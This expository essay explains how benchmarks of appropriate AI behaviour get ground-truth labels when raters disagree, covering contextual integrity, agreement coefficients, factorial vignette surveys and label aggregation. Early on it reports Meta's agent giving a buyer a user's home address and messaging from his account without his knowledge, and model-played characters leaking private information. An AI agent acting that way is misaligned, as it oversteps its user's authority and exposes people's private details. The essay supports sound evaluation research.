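# Ground truth for judgments of appropriate behaviour when people legitimately disagree

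## What a benchmark of appropriate behaviour measures, and why raters split

A norm-conformity benchmark is a fixed set of cases that researchers use to score how well an AI system's judgments or actions fit social norms. Each case describes a situation and something the system might do in it, and carries a label recording whether that behaviour is appropriate. The system's score is the share of cases on which it matches the label. People have to supply the labels, because nobody can calculate whether it is appropriate, for example, to tell a manager about a colleague's illness. Each person gives an appropriateness judgment, a verdict on whether a behaviour fits the norms of the situation. These verdicts often differ, sometimes because people are careless and sometimes for reasons that people who disagree with them would respect.

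Machine learning researchers call the correct answer behind a label its "ground truth". *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes this as the true value of the concept that a label is meant to capture. It adds that this value may be unknown or contested, and that a single true value may not exist. A benchmark still needs an answer key, and researchers disagree about what it should contain when raters disagree.

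### Why an agent that sends messages needs norms

This problem now matters in practice because language models act as well as answer. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, such as sending messages or sharing files. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. The agent struck a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent a message from Robb's account saying that he was there. Robb knew nothing about it. Sellers ordinarily give their address to a buyer who is coming to collect something, so the problem was that the agent did this without telling him.

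Access controls settle only part of what an agent should share. Microsoft's workplace assistant, Copilot, shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but security experts cited by John (2026) in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* say the problem is how much they have permission to see. Goel and Gurevych (2026) point out in *Capable but Careless* that an agent asked to draft a status update for a manager may go through the user's inbox, calendar, to-do list and notes. The agent can read all of these, but a private note or a personal appointment may not belong in the update. A list of secrets would not solve the problem, because the same item can be fine to share with a family group and wrong to share with a colleague. Withholding everything would not work either, because an empty update is useless to the user.

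Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, staged conversations between pairs of characters played by language models. One character held private information and the other sought it. The holders shared the information with rightful recipients who needed it, but also with people who had no claim to it.

### Items, raters and labels

An item is one case in a survey or benchmark, and a rater (or annotator) is a person who judges items. When several raters judge the same item, the researcher has to turn their answers into a label. The majority label is the answer that most raters gave. The soft label is the share of raters who gave each answer.

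In an invented example, the surgery case, an AI assistant tells a manager that a colleague is absent for surgery. Twenty raters read only that sentence, and each answers "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Twelve call the disclosure inappropriate and eight call it appropriate. Three of the ten raters who have managed staff object, compared with nine of the ten who have never managed anyone.

The majority label is "inappropriate". The soft label, .60 inappropriate and .40 appropriate, records the split but not that it runs largely between people who have managed staff and people who haven't. An agent that judges the disclosure inappropriate is marked correct under the majority label of all twenty raters. If the researcher had recruited only people who have managed staff, the majority would have judged it appropriate, 7 to 3, and the same agent would have been marked wrong. In a benchmark of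 100 items with 20 like this one, the choice of raters alone could change the agent's score by 20 points.

Benchmarks for agents often store a single verdict for each case. Goel and Gurevych's AgentCIBench lists what each output must include and must leave out. In *LoSoNA* (2026), a test of norms in group conversations, one fixed language model marks each message as complying or not. In *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2025), Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer tested models against human labels for TikTok posts about a German state election, and concluded that benchmarks built only on consensus labels can overstate what models can do in subjective domains. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who produce labels. Three of them believed that items in their data were genuinely ambiguous, but they needed a single label for each item to use the data as they planned.

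### The five parameters of contextual integrity

Raters of the surgery case are judging a transfer of information, which the theory of contextual integrity can describe exactly. In this theory, which Helen Nissenbaum sets out in *Privacy in Context*, privacy is the flow of information in line with the norms of its context. A context is a structured social setting, such as health care or employment, with its own roles, norms and purposes. Nissenbaum calls a transfer "appropriate" if it conforms to those norms. In her example, a personnel officer acts inappropriately by asking a candidate for a bank manager's job about marital status, but the same question is appropriate between two people who are dating.

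*User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) lists five parameters that describe any such transfer: sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle.

| Parameter | What it specifies | In the surgery case |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | who passes the information on | the AI assistant |
| Recipient | who receives it | a manager |
| Subject | whom it is about | the colleague |
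| Information type | what kind of fact it is | the medical reason for an absence |
| Transmission principle | the terms on which it flows | not stated |

One transmission principle is confidentiality, which bars the recipient from passing the information on. Others are consent and compulsion, which applies to a witness under oath. Friends exchange confidences on a principle of reciprocity, which does not hold between patient and physician.

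Changing one parameter can change the verdict. If the assistant had said only that the colleague was away until Monday, much of the objection would probably disappear. The sender also matters. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated the appropriateness of different ways one player could split a sum of money with a passive recipient. They gave lower ratings when a language model made the split on a person's behalf than when a human did, and the gap was wider for stingy splits than for generous ones. Labels that raters gave with a human secretary in mind may therefore not apply to a software assistant.

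Nissenbaum ties norms to the purposes of their context. Confidentiality in medicine, for instance, encourages people with stigmatised conditions to seek treatment. The surgery case involves a medical fact in a workplace, so one rater may think of medicine and favour confidentiality, while another may think of running a team and consider who will cover the shifts. Nissenbaum also concedes that her theory relies on past practice, and that newer settings such as web search are harder because it is not obvious which context they belong to. An office assistant that can read everyone's calendar seems to be another such setting, and raters have little settled practice to draw on in judging it.

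### Error, missing facts and different standards

Rater error is an answer given for an invalid reason, such as a slip or a misread instruction. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates it from human label variation, which is disagreement that carries information. According to the paper, researchers cannot and should not eliminate this variation. The people Harvey and colleagues interviewed mostly described errors as good-faith mistakes caused by fatigue or by shortcuts, such as judging a text's sentiment from its keywords. In the surgery case, a rater who thought the manager was having surgery would be in error.

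Raters split when an item leaves out facts needed to settle the answer and each rater makes their own assumptions about them. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur. Whether it counts as hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the text alone may not show. The surgery case leaves out whether the colleague agreed to the disclosure, whether this manager supervises the colleague, and whether the manager had asked. A rater who assumes the colleague consented is judging a different situation from one who assumes the colleague spoke in confidence.

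When raters picture the same facts but reach different verdicts, they are applying different standards. Wu and colleagues found such splits when they asked 94 people to judge a language model's replies in 90 privacy-sensitive scenarios, with at least five people judging each scenario. One reply was an email containing a temporary password in plain text. Two participants accepted it, while others said credentials should not be sent by email. Another reply asked a childcare support network for advice and included the children's names. Three participants objected, while two accepted it because they thought the details were relevant to the request.

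Unclear instructions can split raters too. If half of them take "appropriate" to mean lawful and the other half take it to mean considerate, the survey's designers can fix this by rewriting the question and asking again. In practice, the causes of disagreement are hard to separate. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, note that the same text can be clear under one question and ambiguous under another. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that which cause dominates depends partly on how researchers define a true label.

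For a benchmark's purposes, a disagreement is legitimate when it remains after careless answers are removed and each side can recognise the other's answer as a reasonable reading of the case and the question. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, reviewed their own disagreements and marked some as subjective, meaning that they still disagreed but accepted that the other answer rested on a valid understanding of the comment and the labelling scheme. Missing facts and different standards can both produce legitimate disagreement. An item on which raters remain split in this way is a contested item. Legitimate disagreement does not imply that both sides are right, or that an agent may do as it likes.

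The surgery case is probably contested. If management experience made no difference, a gap as wide as the one between 3 in 10 and 9 in 10 would arise only about two times in a hundred, so random slips are a poor explanation. We can't tell from the counts whether the raters who have managed staff apply a different standard or picture different facts, such as a manager who approved the leave and already knows the reason.

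### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers who collect labels commonly report how far their raters agree. The simplest figure is the proportion of items on which two raters give the same answer. It flatters raters who give one answer nearly all the time, because they would often coincide even if neither had read the items. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, corrects for this:

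κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement, and Pₑ is the proportion that chance would produce if each rater kept their overall rate of each answer but assigned the answers to items at random. Kappa is 1 when two raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

Suppose two raters judge 100 items and agree on 84. If each rates 90 items "appropriate", we would expect them to agree by chance on .90 × .90 = .81 of the items as "appropriate" and .10 × .10 = .01 as "inappropriate". Expected chance agreement (Pₑ) is then .82, and kappa is (.84 − .82) / (1 − .82), or .11. If each instead rates 50 items "appropriate", Pₑ is .25 + .25 = .50 and kappa is (.84 − .50) / (1 − .50), or .68.

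| | Each says "appropriate" 90 times | Each says "appropriate" 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "appropriate" | 82 items | 42 items |
| Both say "inappropriate" | 2 items | 42 items |
| They disagree | 16 items | 16 items |
| Observed agreement | .84 | .84 |
| Chance agreement | .82 | .50 |
| Kappa | .11 | .68 |

High agreement combined with low kappa is known as the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it begins to appear once the more common answer exceeds about 60 per cent. Safety evaluations often have skewed labels, which is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the corrected coefficients. But the low kappa in the example also reflects real disagreement. Each rater says "appropriate" 90 times, and of the 18 items that at least one rater objects to, both object to only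 2. The raters hardly agree on which behaviours are violations, and a benchmark for catching violations depends on those items.

Cohen's kappa applies to two raters who judge the same items. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines a more general coefficient, alpha, as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and on an ordered scale it counts small disagreements less than large ones. It estimates chance disagreement from all the raters' pooled answers and adjusts for small samples, so it can differ slightly from kappa. In the worked example, alpha is .12 and .68.

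Each participant in the study by Wu and colleagues rated only five of the 90 scenarios, mostly on five-point scales, and agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was .36. Ruiz and colleagues followed Krippendorff in treating an alpha of .667 as the threshold for reliable labels. Their raters reached .81 on whether a post was political but only .48 on whether it was intolerant.

Raters can agree because they share the same flawed assumption, as Harvey and colleagues warn, so a high agreement coefficient does not make a label correct. Nor can we tell from a low coefficient why raters disagree. In the surgery case, 36 of the 45 possible pairs among the ten raters who have never managed staff give the same answer, as do 24 of the 45 pairs among the ten who have. Only 34 of the 100 mixed pairs agree. Across all twenty raters, 94 of the 190 pairs agree, which is about what we would expect if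 they answered by tossing coins.

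## How factorial vignette surveys measure normative judgments

In the surgery case, twenty people judge a single situation. We can see that they disagree, but not which features each person was responding to. Researchers use factorial vignette surveys to find out. Each respondent rates a series of short descriptions, or vignettes, whose features the researcher varies systematically. The researcher then uses the ratings to estimate how much each feature matters.

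The sociologist Peter Rossi developed the factorial vignette survey. According to NYU Shanghai's summary of a talk by the sociologist Guillermina Jasso, the method grew out of comments about showing people vignettes of fictitious families, which Rossi's adviser, Paul Lazarsfeld, made on his dissertation. Rossi combined the control of a factorial experiment, in which the researcher sets several features at once, with the variety of a social survey.

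This control is useful because features that affect people's judgments often occur together in real life. Lang (2020), in *Scaling Level of Responses, Heaping and Censoring in Factorial Surveys*, gives the example of fair pay, where an employee's gender, number of children and working hours correlate so strongly that it is hard to tell which of them affects people's opinions. In an office, managers mostly hear about absences because they have to arrange cover. If people accept such disclosures, we don't know whether the recipient or the purpose makes them acceptable. In a vignette, the researcher can separate the two by describing a manager who wants to know only out of curiosity and a teammate who arranges the cover.

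Vignettes also make it harder for respondents to give the answer they think they ought to give. Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016), in *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, wanted to know whether Austrians think women and men should earn the same for the same job. They expected people to say yes out of politeness if asked directly, so they asked respondents to assign a fair income to fictitious employees instead. Each respondent saw either only women or only men, so that nobody could guess the purpose of the study.

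### From dimensions to decks

The researcher starts by choosing dimensions, which are the features that will vary, and the levels that each dimension can take. For the surgery case, contextual integrity suggests most of the dimensions:

| Dimension | Levels |
|---|---|
| Recipient | manager, teammate, human resources officer, receptionist, client |
| Information type | absence only, return date, surgery, psychiatric appointment, bereavement, job interview elsewhere |
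| Purpose | arranging cover, updating leave records, sending a card, satisfying curiosity |
| Consent | the colleague agreed, the colleague did not agree |

The vignette universe is the set of all possible combinations. Here it contains 5 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 240 vignettes.

Some combinations make no sense, such as a client updating a firm's leave records. Removing that pairing deletes 12 vignettes (six information types, with and without consent) and leaves 228. In *When Do Data Collection and Use Become a Matter of Concern?*, Vitak, Liao and colleagues (2023) cut their set of possible vignettes from 6,912 to 5,232 in this way, dropping cases such as a doctor who uses patients' data to improve traffic flow. They were concerned that people who see absurd cases may stop applying the principles they would use in real ones. The drawback of these deletions is that recipient and purpose no longer vary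 quite independently.

If the universe of vignettes is too large to use in full, the researcher draws a sample from it. The simplest method is a random draw. The alternative is D-efficient sampling, in which a computer searches for a subset where the dimensions correlate as little as possible and each level appears about equally often. According to Lang, D-efficient sampling reduces correlations more effectively than random sampling and can still be used when some combinations have been deleted.

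A small sample of vignettes can still make some effects impossible to separate. For example, consent might matter more for medical facts than for others. Statisticians call this an interaction, and researchers can estimate it only if the sample keeps it distinct from other effects. A design's "resolution" describes how many effects remain distinct. *Vignette Analysis* (Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer, 2022) explains that a higher resolution protects better against bias but usually requires more vignettes.

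Respondents can't rate hundreds of vignettes carefully, so the researcher divides the vignettes into decks and randomly assigns each respondent one deck. Twelve decks of 19 would cover the 228 vignettes, and 120 respondents would supply ten ratings per vignette. Steiner and colleagues gave each respondent nine of their 162 vignettes. They warn that the other vignettes in a deck can influence how a respondent judges each one. For example, a disclosure to a manager may look harmless after several disclosures to clients. Martin and Shilton (2016), in *Putting mobile application privacy in context*, avoided fixed decks by drawing 40 vignettes at random for each respondent.

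Respondents rate each vignette, and the wording of the question determines what their ratings measure. If they rate it "appropriate" for an agent to tell a manager something, they could mean that the agent may do so or that it must. *Probing the Character of Norms* (Jasso and Opp, 1997), a factorial survey of norms of political action in Leipzig, distinguishes norms that require an action, norms that forbid it and norms that do both. A benchmark that records only "appropriate" or "inappropriate" doesn't distinguish actions that are permitted from actions that are required.

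### Jasso's equation for each respondent

Rossi and his co-author Andy Anderson thought of judgments as the product of a "social calculus". In Lang's account, this consists of weights that a society agrees on, plus individual deviations from that consensus. Whether people actually share the weights is an empirical question, and Jasso (2006), in *Factorial Survey Methods for Studying Beliefs and Judgments*, set out a framework for answering it. It gives each respondent a separate equation, which in linear form is:

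yᵢⱼ = aᵢ + Σₖ bᵢₖxⱼₖ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is respondent i's rating of vignette j, xⱼₖ is 1 if the vignette has feature k and 0 otherwise, and bᵢₖ is the weight this respondent puts on that feature. The baseline aᵢ is the respondent's rating when every x is 0, and eᵢⱼ is the unexplained remainder. A dimension with five levels needs four weights, because the fifth level is the point of comparison. The surgery survey therefore needs 4 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 13 weights and a baseline for each person. With 19 ratings per person, there are only five more ratings than quantities to estimate, so the individual estimates would be very rough. A researcher who wants better individual estimates needs more vignettes per person or fewer levels.

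Jasso's framework includes tests of whether respondents share one equation. A standard way to do this is to fit the data twice, once with a single equation for everybody and once with a separate equation for each person, and compare the errors:

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / ((N − 1)(K + 1))] / [S₂ / (N(J − K − 1))]

S₁ is the sum of squared errors under the single equation, and S₂ is the sum under separate equations. N is the number of respondents, J is the number of vignettes each one rates, and K is the number of weights. Separate equations always fit at least as well as a single one, so the test compares the improvement in fit with what would be expected by chance. If F is large, the respondents do not share an equation. If F is small, they may share one, or the decks may be too short to show the difference.

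Researchers can also use the framework to study why people weigh factors differently. In the surgery case, they could test whether people who have managed staff put more weight on arranging cover, or have a higher baseline and are more tolerant of every kind of disclosure.

Most researchers now estimate everyone's ratings together in a multilevel model, so called because ratings sit within respondents. Martin and Shilton use this form:

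yᵢⱼ = β₀ + Σₖ βₖxⱼₖ + Σₕ γₕzᵢₕ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

The weights βₖ are now common to all respondents. The terms zᵢₕ are characteristics of the respondent, such as age, and γₕ are their effects. The term uᵢ is how far the respondent's ratings are above or below those of similar people. Researchers use the same kind of model, without the x and z terms, to calculate the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between respondents' average ratings. Researchers can also let the weights vary between respondents by replacing βₖ with βₖ + vᵢₖ, where vᵢₖ is the respondent's departure from the average weight. *Analyzing factorial survey data with structural equation models* (Weijters, Davidov and Baumgartner, 2023) lists individual regressions and multilevel models among the methods for estimating these weights.

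An average weight can be misleading when people differ. Suppose two respondents, Ana and Ben, rate disclosures to a manager on a scale from −100 to 100. Both give −30 when the assistant mentions the surgery without the colleague's consent, and add 60 points if it gives only the return date. Ana adds another 60 points if the colleague consented, but Ben adds nothing because he thinks employees can hardly refuse when a manager wants to know.

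| What the assistant tells the manager | Ana | Ben | Average equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, without consent | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Surgery, with consent | 30 | −30 | 0 |
| Return date, without consent | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Return date, with consent | 90 | 30 | 60 |

The average equation gives consent a weight of 30, which matches neither person's weight. It predicts a neutral rating for the surgery with consent, the one case where Ana and Ben reach opposite verdicts. A multilevel model with common weights would wrongly treat Ana as generally more lenient than Ben, although their ratings are identical whenever the colleague has not agreed. Only a model that lets the weights vary between people would show that they disagree about how much consent matters. A benchmark designer who sees only the averages would probably mistake the contested item for one nobody feels strongly about.

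### What the privacy surveys found

Privacy researchers have used the method widely because the parameters of contextual integrity convert easily into vignette dimensions. Martin and Shilton ran a survey about phone apps four times between May 2013 and February 2014, collecting ratings of 77,480 vignettes from 1,915 people in the United States. Respondents used a slider from −100 to 100 to show how far they agreed that an app met their privacy expectations. Some rated apps that used data to target advertisements, which averaged −18, and others rated apps that tracked users, which averaged −43. Neither practice met expectations overall.

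In the advertising vignettes, the type of information explained 26 per cent of the variation in ratings. Using someone's contact list instead of demographic data lowered the rating by 70 points, and using their images lowered it by 79. In the tracking vignettes, what the company did with the data mattered most. Selling it to a data exchange lowered the rating by 47 points compared with using it to show the same person later advertisements. Who collected the data explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in either survey.

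The type of app had little effect on ratings on average, except that respondents rated banking and symptom-checking apps lower. But this average combined opposing effects. Using location data to target advertisements raised ratings for weather and navigation apps and lowered them for games and social networks. Researchers would have missed this if they had asked only whether location data is private.

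Martin and Shilton also fitted a separate regression for each respondent. On average, these explained 84 per cent of the variation in a person's ratings for advertising and 80 per cent for tracking. But the regressions fitted roughly 17 weights for advertising and 23 for tracking to only 40 ratings. With that many weights, even random answers would give averages of about 44 and 59 per cent. Respondents do seem to have applied consistent standards, but the raw percentages overstate how consistent they were.

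The intraclass correlation was 22 per cent for advertising and 34 per cent for tracking, so people differed noticeably in how strict they were. But age, gender, trust in apps and general concern about privacy explained only 5 and 7 per cent of the variation, respectively. Most of the difference in strictness therefore seems to come from something these questions did not measure.

Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, used factorial vignettes to test two established ways of studying privacy attitudes, which were asking people what kinds of information are "sensitive" and sorting people into Alan Westin's three categories (privacy fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned). They asked 569 respondents to rate vignettes that varied who received the information and how the recipient used it. Both factors strongly affected whether a use of sensitive information met respondents'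 expectations, while Westin's categories mattered much less. Even the unconcerned judged that, on average, the vignettes did not meet their expectations, and the researchers concluded that respondents across the categories had "a common vision of what constitutes a privacy violation".

Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues scaled this up in *Internet of Things in Context*. They generated 3,840 information flows from smart-home devices by automatically combining values of the contextual integrity parameters, and 1,731 online workers rated them on a five-point scale of acceptability. Respondents found flows for advertising or indefinite storage especially unacceptable. The paper includes a grid of average ratings for each pairing of recipient and transmission principle, which is close to the form a benchmark designer would want. But a middling average could mean either that everyone was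 lukewarm or that respondents split as Ana and Ben do.

Norms may also differ between countries. Vitak and colleagues asked 329 Americans and 511 Dutch people to each rate 32 vignettes about the use of personal data. The type and amount of data affected how concerned the Americans were, but had no statistically significant effect on the Dutch. Law enforcement worried the Dutch less than local government did, while the Americans' concern did not differ significantly between the two. Some of these differences may reflect recruitment, since the Dutch formed a nationally representative sample, while the Americans came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and were on average ten years younger.

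The study also had a translation problem that matters for any multilingual benchmark. "Appropriate" has no direct Dutch equivalent, and the nearest word the researchers found, *gerechtvaardigd*, emphasises legality over social norms, so they compared ratings of concern instead. Concern is an imperfect substitute because its correlation with appropriateness was −.58, so each accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other.

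Hoyle, Stark and colleagues, in *Privacy Norms and Preferences for Photos Posted Online*, tried to separate shared norms from personal preferences. Their 279 respondents each judged ten photos taken inside homes, saying whether each photo was private and should not appear on social media. They answered as someone who had seen the photo, as the person who took it, and as a person in it or the owner of the home. The photos varied in room type, number of people, and whether a screen was visible.

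Some features of a photo moved judgments in the same direction whatever a respondent's own attitudes. For respondents who imagined coming across the photo online, the odds of calling it private were 3.7 times as high if it showed one woman as if it showed nobody. If it showed a man and a woman together, the odds were .15 times as high. Bedrooms made no difference, contrary to the researchers' prediction. People who described themselves as private had 2.8 times the odds of calling a photo private. Respondents were also stricter about most photos when they imagined that the picture showed them or their own home.

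Hoyle and colleagues conclude that people share norms about such photos. This is right in the sense that most people's judgments respond to the same features, but most people do not necessarily reach the same verdict. Photos of a lone woman drew the most objections, yet when respondents imagined seeing or taking them, they judged only 35 to 37 per cent of them private. A benchmark label records a verdict, so a shared response to a feature is not enough to justify a single label.

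### When an AI agent does the sharing

The surveys above asked about companies and people. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people set different limits on what can be shared when an AI agent sends the message. They used 60 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a dataset of information flows that violate established privacy norms. For each scenario, a language model wrote nine versions of the message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. In a scenario about a survivor of domestic violence, the least revealing version says that a friend is settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing version names her, says where she jogs each morning and identifies the support meeting she attended.

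The researchers randomly assigned 169 participants to imagine themselves as the sender of the message, its recipient or the person it was about. They told half the groups that the sender's AI assistant would share the information automatically, while the other half judged messages the sender sent personally. Each participant marked the nine versions of each of ten scenarios as comfortable or not. In 72 per cent of the resulting 1,650 sets of nine answers, the participant accepted some versions and rejected others, so a single yes-or-no question about the scenario would not have shown which versions they accepted.

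Having an AI agent as sender did not significantly lower acceptance overall, but it made participants less tolerant of messages that identified someone. The effect was clearest among recipients. When the sender was sharing information about themselves, recipients' acceptance of fully identifiable messages fell by 28 to 30 percentage points if an AI agent sent them. When the information was about someone else, acceptance of these messages fell by 13 to 15 points, but acceptance of more detailed messages that identified nobody rose by 14 to 16 points. The people the messages were about showed no significant shift for any version. These breakdowns by role come from an exploratory analysis and deserve less confidence than the overall result.

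In the money-splitting experiment described earlier, average ratings were lower when a language model acted for a person. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that people's tolerance for an agent sharing information depends heavily on what the message contains. An assistant that tells a manager about an absence has to say who is absent, which is the kind of message people tolerate less from an agent. The twenty raters of the surgery case also weren't told whether to judge as the colleague, the manager or an onlooker, which could explain some of their disagreement.

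Participants often disagreed. Two people who judged the same scenario in the same role, with the same kind of sender, gave matching answers for 59 per cent of the nine versions on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected if both had accepted or rejected messages at random. One participant's answers to two different scenarios matched more often, at 64 per cent. In the statistical models, differences between participants accounted for three to seven times as much variance as differences between scenarios.

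Differences between the two studies could explain why this result seems to contradict Martin and Nissenbaum's "common vision". Guo and colleagues asked what people would be comfortable with, which is closer to a preference than to a judgment about a norm. Their scenarios also all came from a set of norm violations, so they varied less in how objectionable they were. If the study had included scenarios that almost everyone accepts, differences between scenarios would have explained more of the variation in responses. How much people appear to disagree therefore depends partly on which scenarios researchers choose.

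### Fatigue, order and heaped ratings

Long series of similar vignettes could tire respondents and make them careless. Martin and Shilton checked whether ratings changed towards the end of their 40 vignettes and found no sign of fatigue. Respondents needed one or two vignettes to get used to the task, but leaving those out did not change the results. The survey took about ten minutes, so this is only weak evidence that longer surveys avoid fatigue. Sauer, Auspurg and colleagues point out that many earlier factorial surveys used homogeneous groups, most often students, who may cope better with repetitive reading than the general public.

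The order of the vignettes appears to matter little. In *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments*, Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz (2020) compared a random order with one that put extreme cases first to show respondents early on how wide a range to expect. They found hardly any difference in the estimated weights across 7,895 vignettes on fair earnings, rated by 408 people. Within a vignette, people may give more weight to whichever dimension they read first. Verneuer-Emre and colleagues describe the research on order, wording and presentation as "partly inconclusive". Designers can guard against such an effect by varying the order of dimensions between respondents.

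Lang questions a more basic assumption of the usual analysis, that people weigh every feature, add up the results and report the total on an even scale. Ratings often pile up at the midpoint or the ends of the scale, which researchers call heaping, and Lang argues that this happens because people use simple rules. A respondent might first check whether the colleague agreed and, if so, accept the disclosure. If not, the respondent might object only to medical facts. For this person, the type of information matters a lot, but only without consent, so a single average weight would be wrong whether or not the colleague agreed. Lang found that heaped ratings are common and that respondents probably do judge in steps, starting with the most salient features.

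Ratings can also cluster at the end of the scale. In the survey by Vitak and colleagues, the average appropriateness rating was about 1.7 out of 5 in both countries, and the spread around that average implies that at least about half of the ratings were at the lowest point. Respondents who had already given the lowest rating could not show that another case was worse. This matters little for a benchmark that needs only yes-or-no labels, but a designer who wants to rank violations by severity would need a scale with more points at the low end, or milder cases.

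### Hypothetical judgments and real behaviour

People who rate vignettes face no consequences for their answers, and they may decide differently when something is at stake. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto tested this in Switzerland, where many municipalities held referendums from 1970 until 2003 on which immigrants could become citizens, according to MIT News. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, they compared the effects of immigrants' characteristics in those votes with their effects in surveys about hypothetical applicants. The closest match came from a paired design, in which respondents evaluated two immigrants side by side. On average, its estimates were within two percentage points of the effects in the real votes.

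This is good evidence that hypothetical choices can reproduce real ones. But it favours a format that benchmarks seldom use. Benchmark raters usually judge one case at a time, as respondents in a standard factorial survey do. Voting on a written profile is also more like answering a survey than most decisions are, and Yamamoto told MIT News that real decisions have components that surveys lack.

A study of hiring by Forster and Neugebauer (2024) compared a factorial survey with a field experiment and drew a more sceptical conclusion. Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating FS Experiments Is Bad Practice*, replied that the two parts of the study had not measured the same thing. The field experiment left out some levels of three factors, and half the applicants in the survey were college dropouts. The average effect of one factor depends on how often each level of the other factors appears, so the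 results could differ even if employers behaved the same way in both settings.

In the surgery survey, for example, suppose consent raises ratings by 60 points for medical facts and makes no difference for anything else. Two of the six information types are medical, so if all six appear equally often, the average effect of consent is 20 points. If the researcher had made four of them medical, the average effect would have been 40 points, even with no change in anyone's opinion. Steiner and colleagues likewise caution that findings do not automatically extend to features and levels outside the study. For a benchmark, it is safer to use the weights for specific combinations than a general finding that "consent matters".

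Behaviour is an imperfect test of norms because people sometimes do things they consider inappropriate. Privacy sceptics often point out that people who express concern in surveys still join loyalty schemes and hand over their data. Martin and Nissenbaum reply that this mismatch does not show the concern is insincere, because general survey questions leave out the details that people's choices depend on. Their vignettes include those details but still measure judgments about imagined cases.

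Steiner and colleagues checked part of their work against facts by asking respondents to estimate what each fictitious employee really earned, then comparing the implied gender gap with official Austrian income data. No official record exists of what is appropriate. The nearest equivalent would be to ask the people involved in a real exchange, such as the absent colleague and the manager, to judge the message the assistant actually sent. None of the privacy surveys described here did that.

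## The view that each case has one right label

Most benchmarks for agents are based on the view that each case has one right label. On this view, the raters who chose a different label in the surgery case were mistaken, and the researcher's task is to find the right label as reliably as possible.

There are good reasons to want one right label for each case. Benchmarks are meant to compare systems, and two laboratories can compare scores only if they use the same answer key. An assistant also has to act, and however raters are divided, it must either mention the surgery to the manager or keep quiet. Many disagreements between raters come from slips and misreadings, and labels that preserved them would reward systems for reproducing mistakes. Some norms are also rules that somebody has the authority to set. If an employer forbids its assistants to pass on medical reasons for an absence, a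 rater who thinks the policy allows the disclosure has misread it, however many others agree.

Only the appeal to law or policy shows that a right answer exists. An answer key that researchers filled in by tossing coins would make scores just as comparable and give an agent equally clear instructions. The argument from mistakes assumes that people would agree once the mistakes were gone, which is true of only some items.

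### Majority vote

The simplest way to get a single label is to take the majority vote. In the surgery case twelve raters object and eight don't, so the label is "inappropriate". The usual justification is that if raters are right more often than wrong, and err independently, their mistakes tend to cancel out. Three independent raters who are each right 80 per cent of the time will have a correct majority about 90 per cent of the time.

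We can use the same reasoning to work out how confident to be in the result. Suppose all twenty raters are right 80 per cent of the time and the two labels are equally likely beforehand. Each objection then multiplies the odds of "inappropriate" by four (.8/.2), and each acceptance divides them by four. Twelve objections and eight acceptances give odds of 4⁴, or 256 to 1, the same as if only four people had voted and all had objected.

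But raters that accurate would seldom split so evenly, because eight or more of the twenty would be wrong in only about 3 per cent of cases. Raters who are right 60 per cent of the time would typically split 12 to 8, and the odds that the majority is right would be about 5 to 1. The strength of the vote as evidence therefore depends on the raters' accuracy, which can't be determined from a simple count.

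### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's accuracy without knowing the true answers. Their example was patient records, which contain errors of measurement. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips with labels for states such as boredom and confusion, applies the method in four steps:

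1. Guess the correct label of every item from the raters' answers.
2. Compare each rater's answers with these guesses to estimate that rater's error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds has passed.

Step 3 uses this formula:

p(yᵢ = k | answers) ∝ πₖ ∏ₘ θₘ(zᵢₘ | k)

Here yᵢ is the true label of item i, and πₖ is the share of items whose true label is k. The term θₘ(zᵢₘ | k) is the probability that rater m gives the answer zᵢₘ when the true label is k.

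Suppose Ana objects to 90 per cent of inappropriate disclosures and 10 per cent of appropriate ones, while Ben and Cara each object to 60 per cent of inappropriate ones and 40 per cent of appropriate ones. For one disclosure, Ana objects and the other two don't. If both labels are equally common, "inappropriate" gets .5 × .9 × .4 × .4 = .072 and "appropriate" gets .5 × .1 × .6 × .6 = .018. Under the model, the probability of "inappropriate" is therefore 80 per cent, even though the majority didn't object. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends this method over majority voting when raters have different patterns of error.

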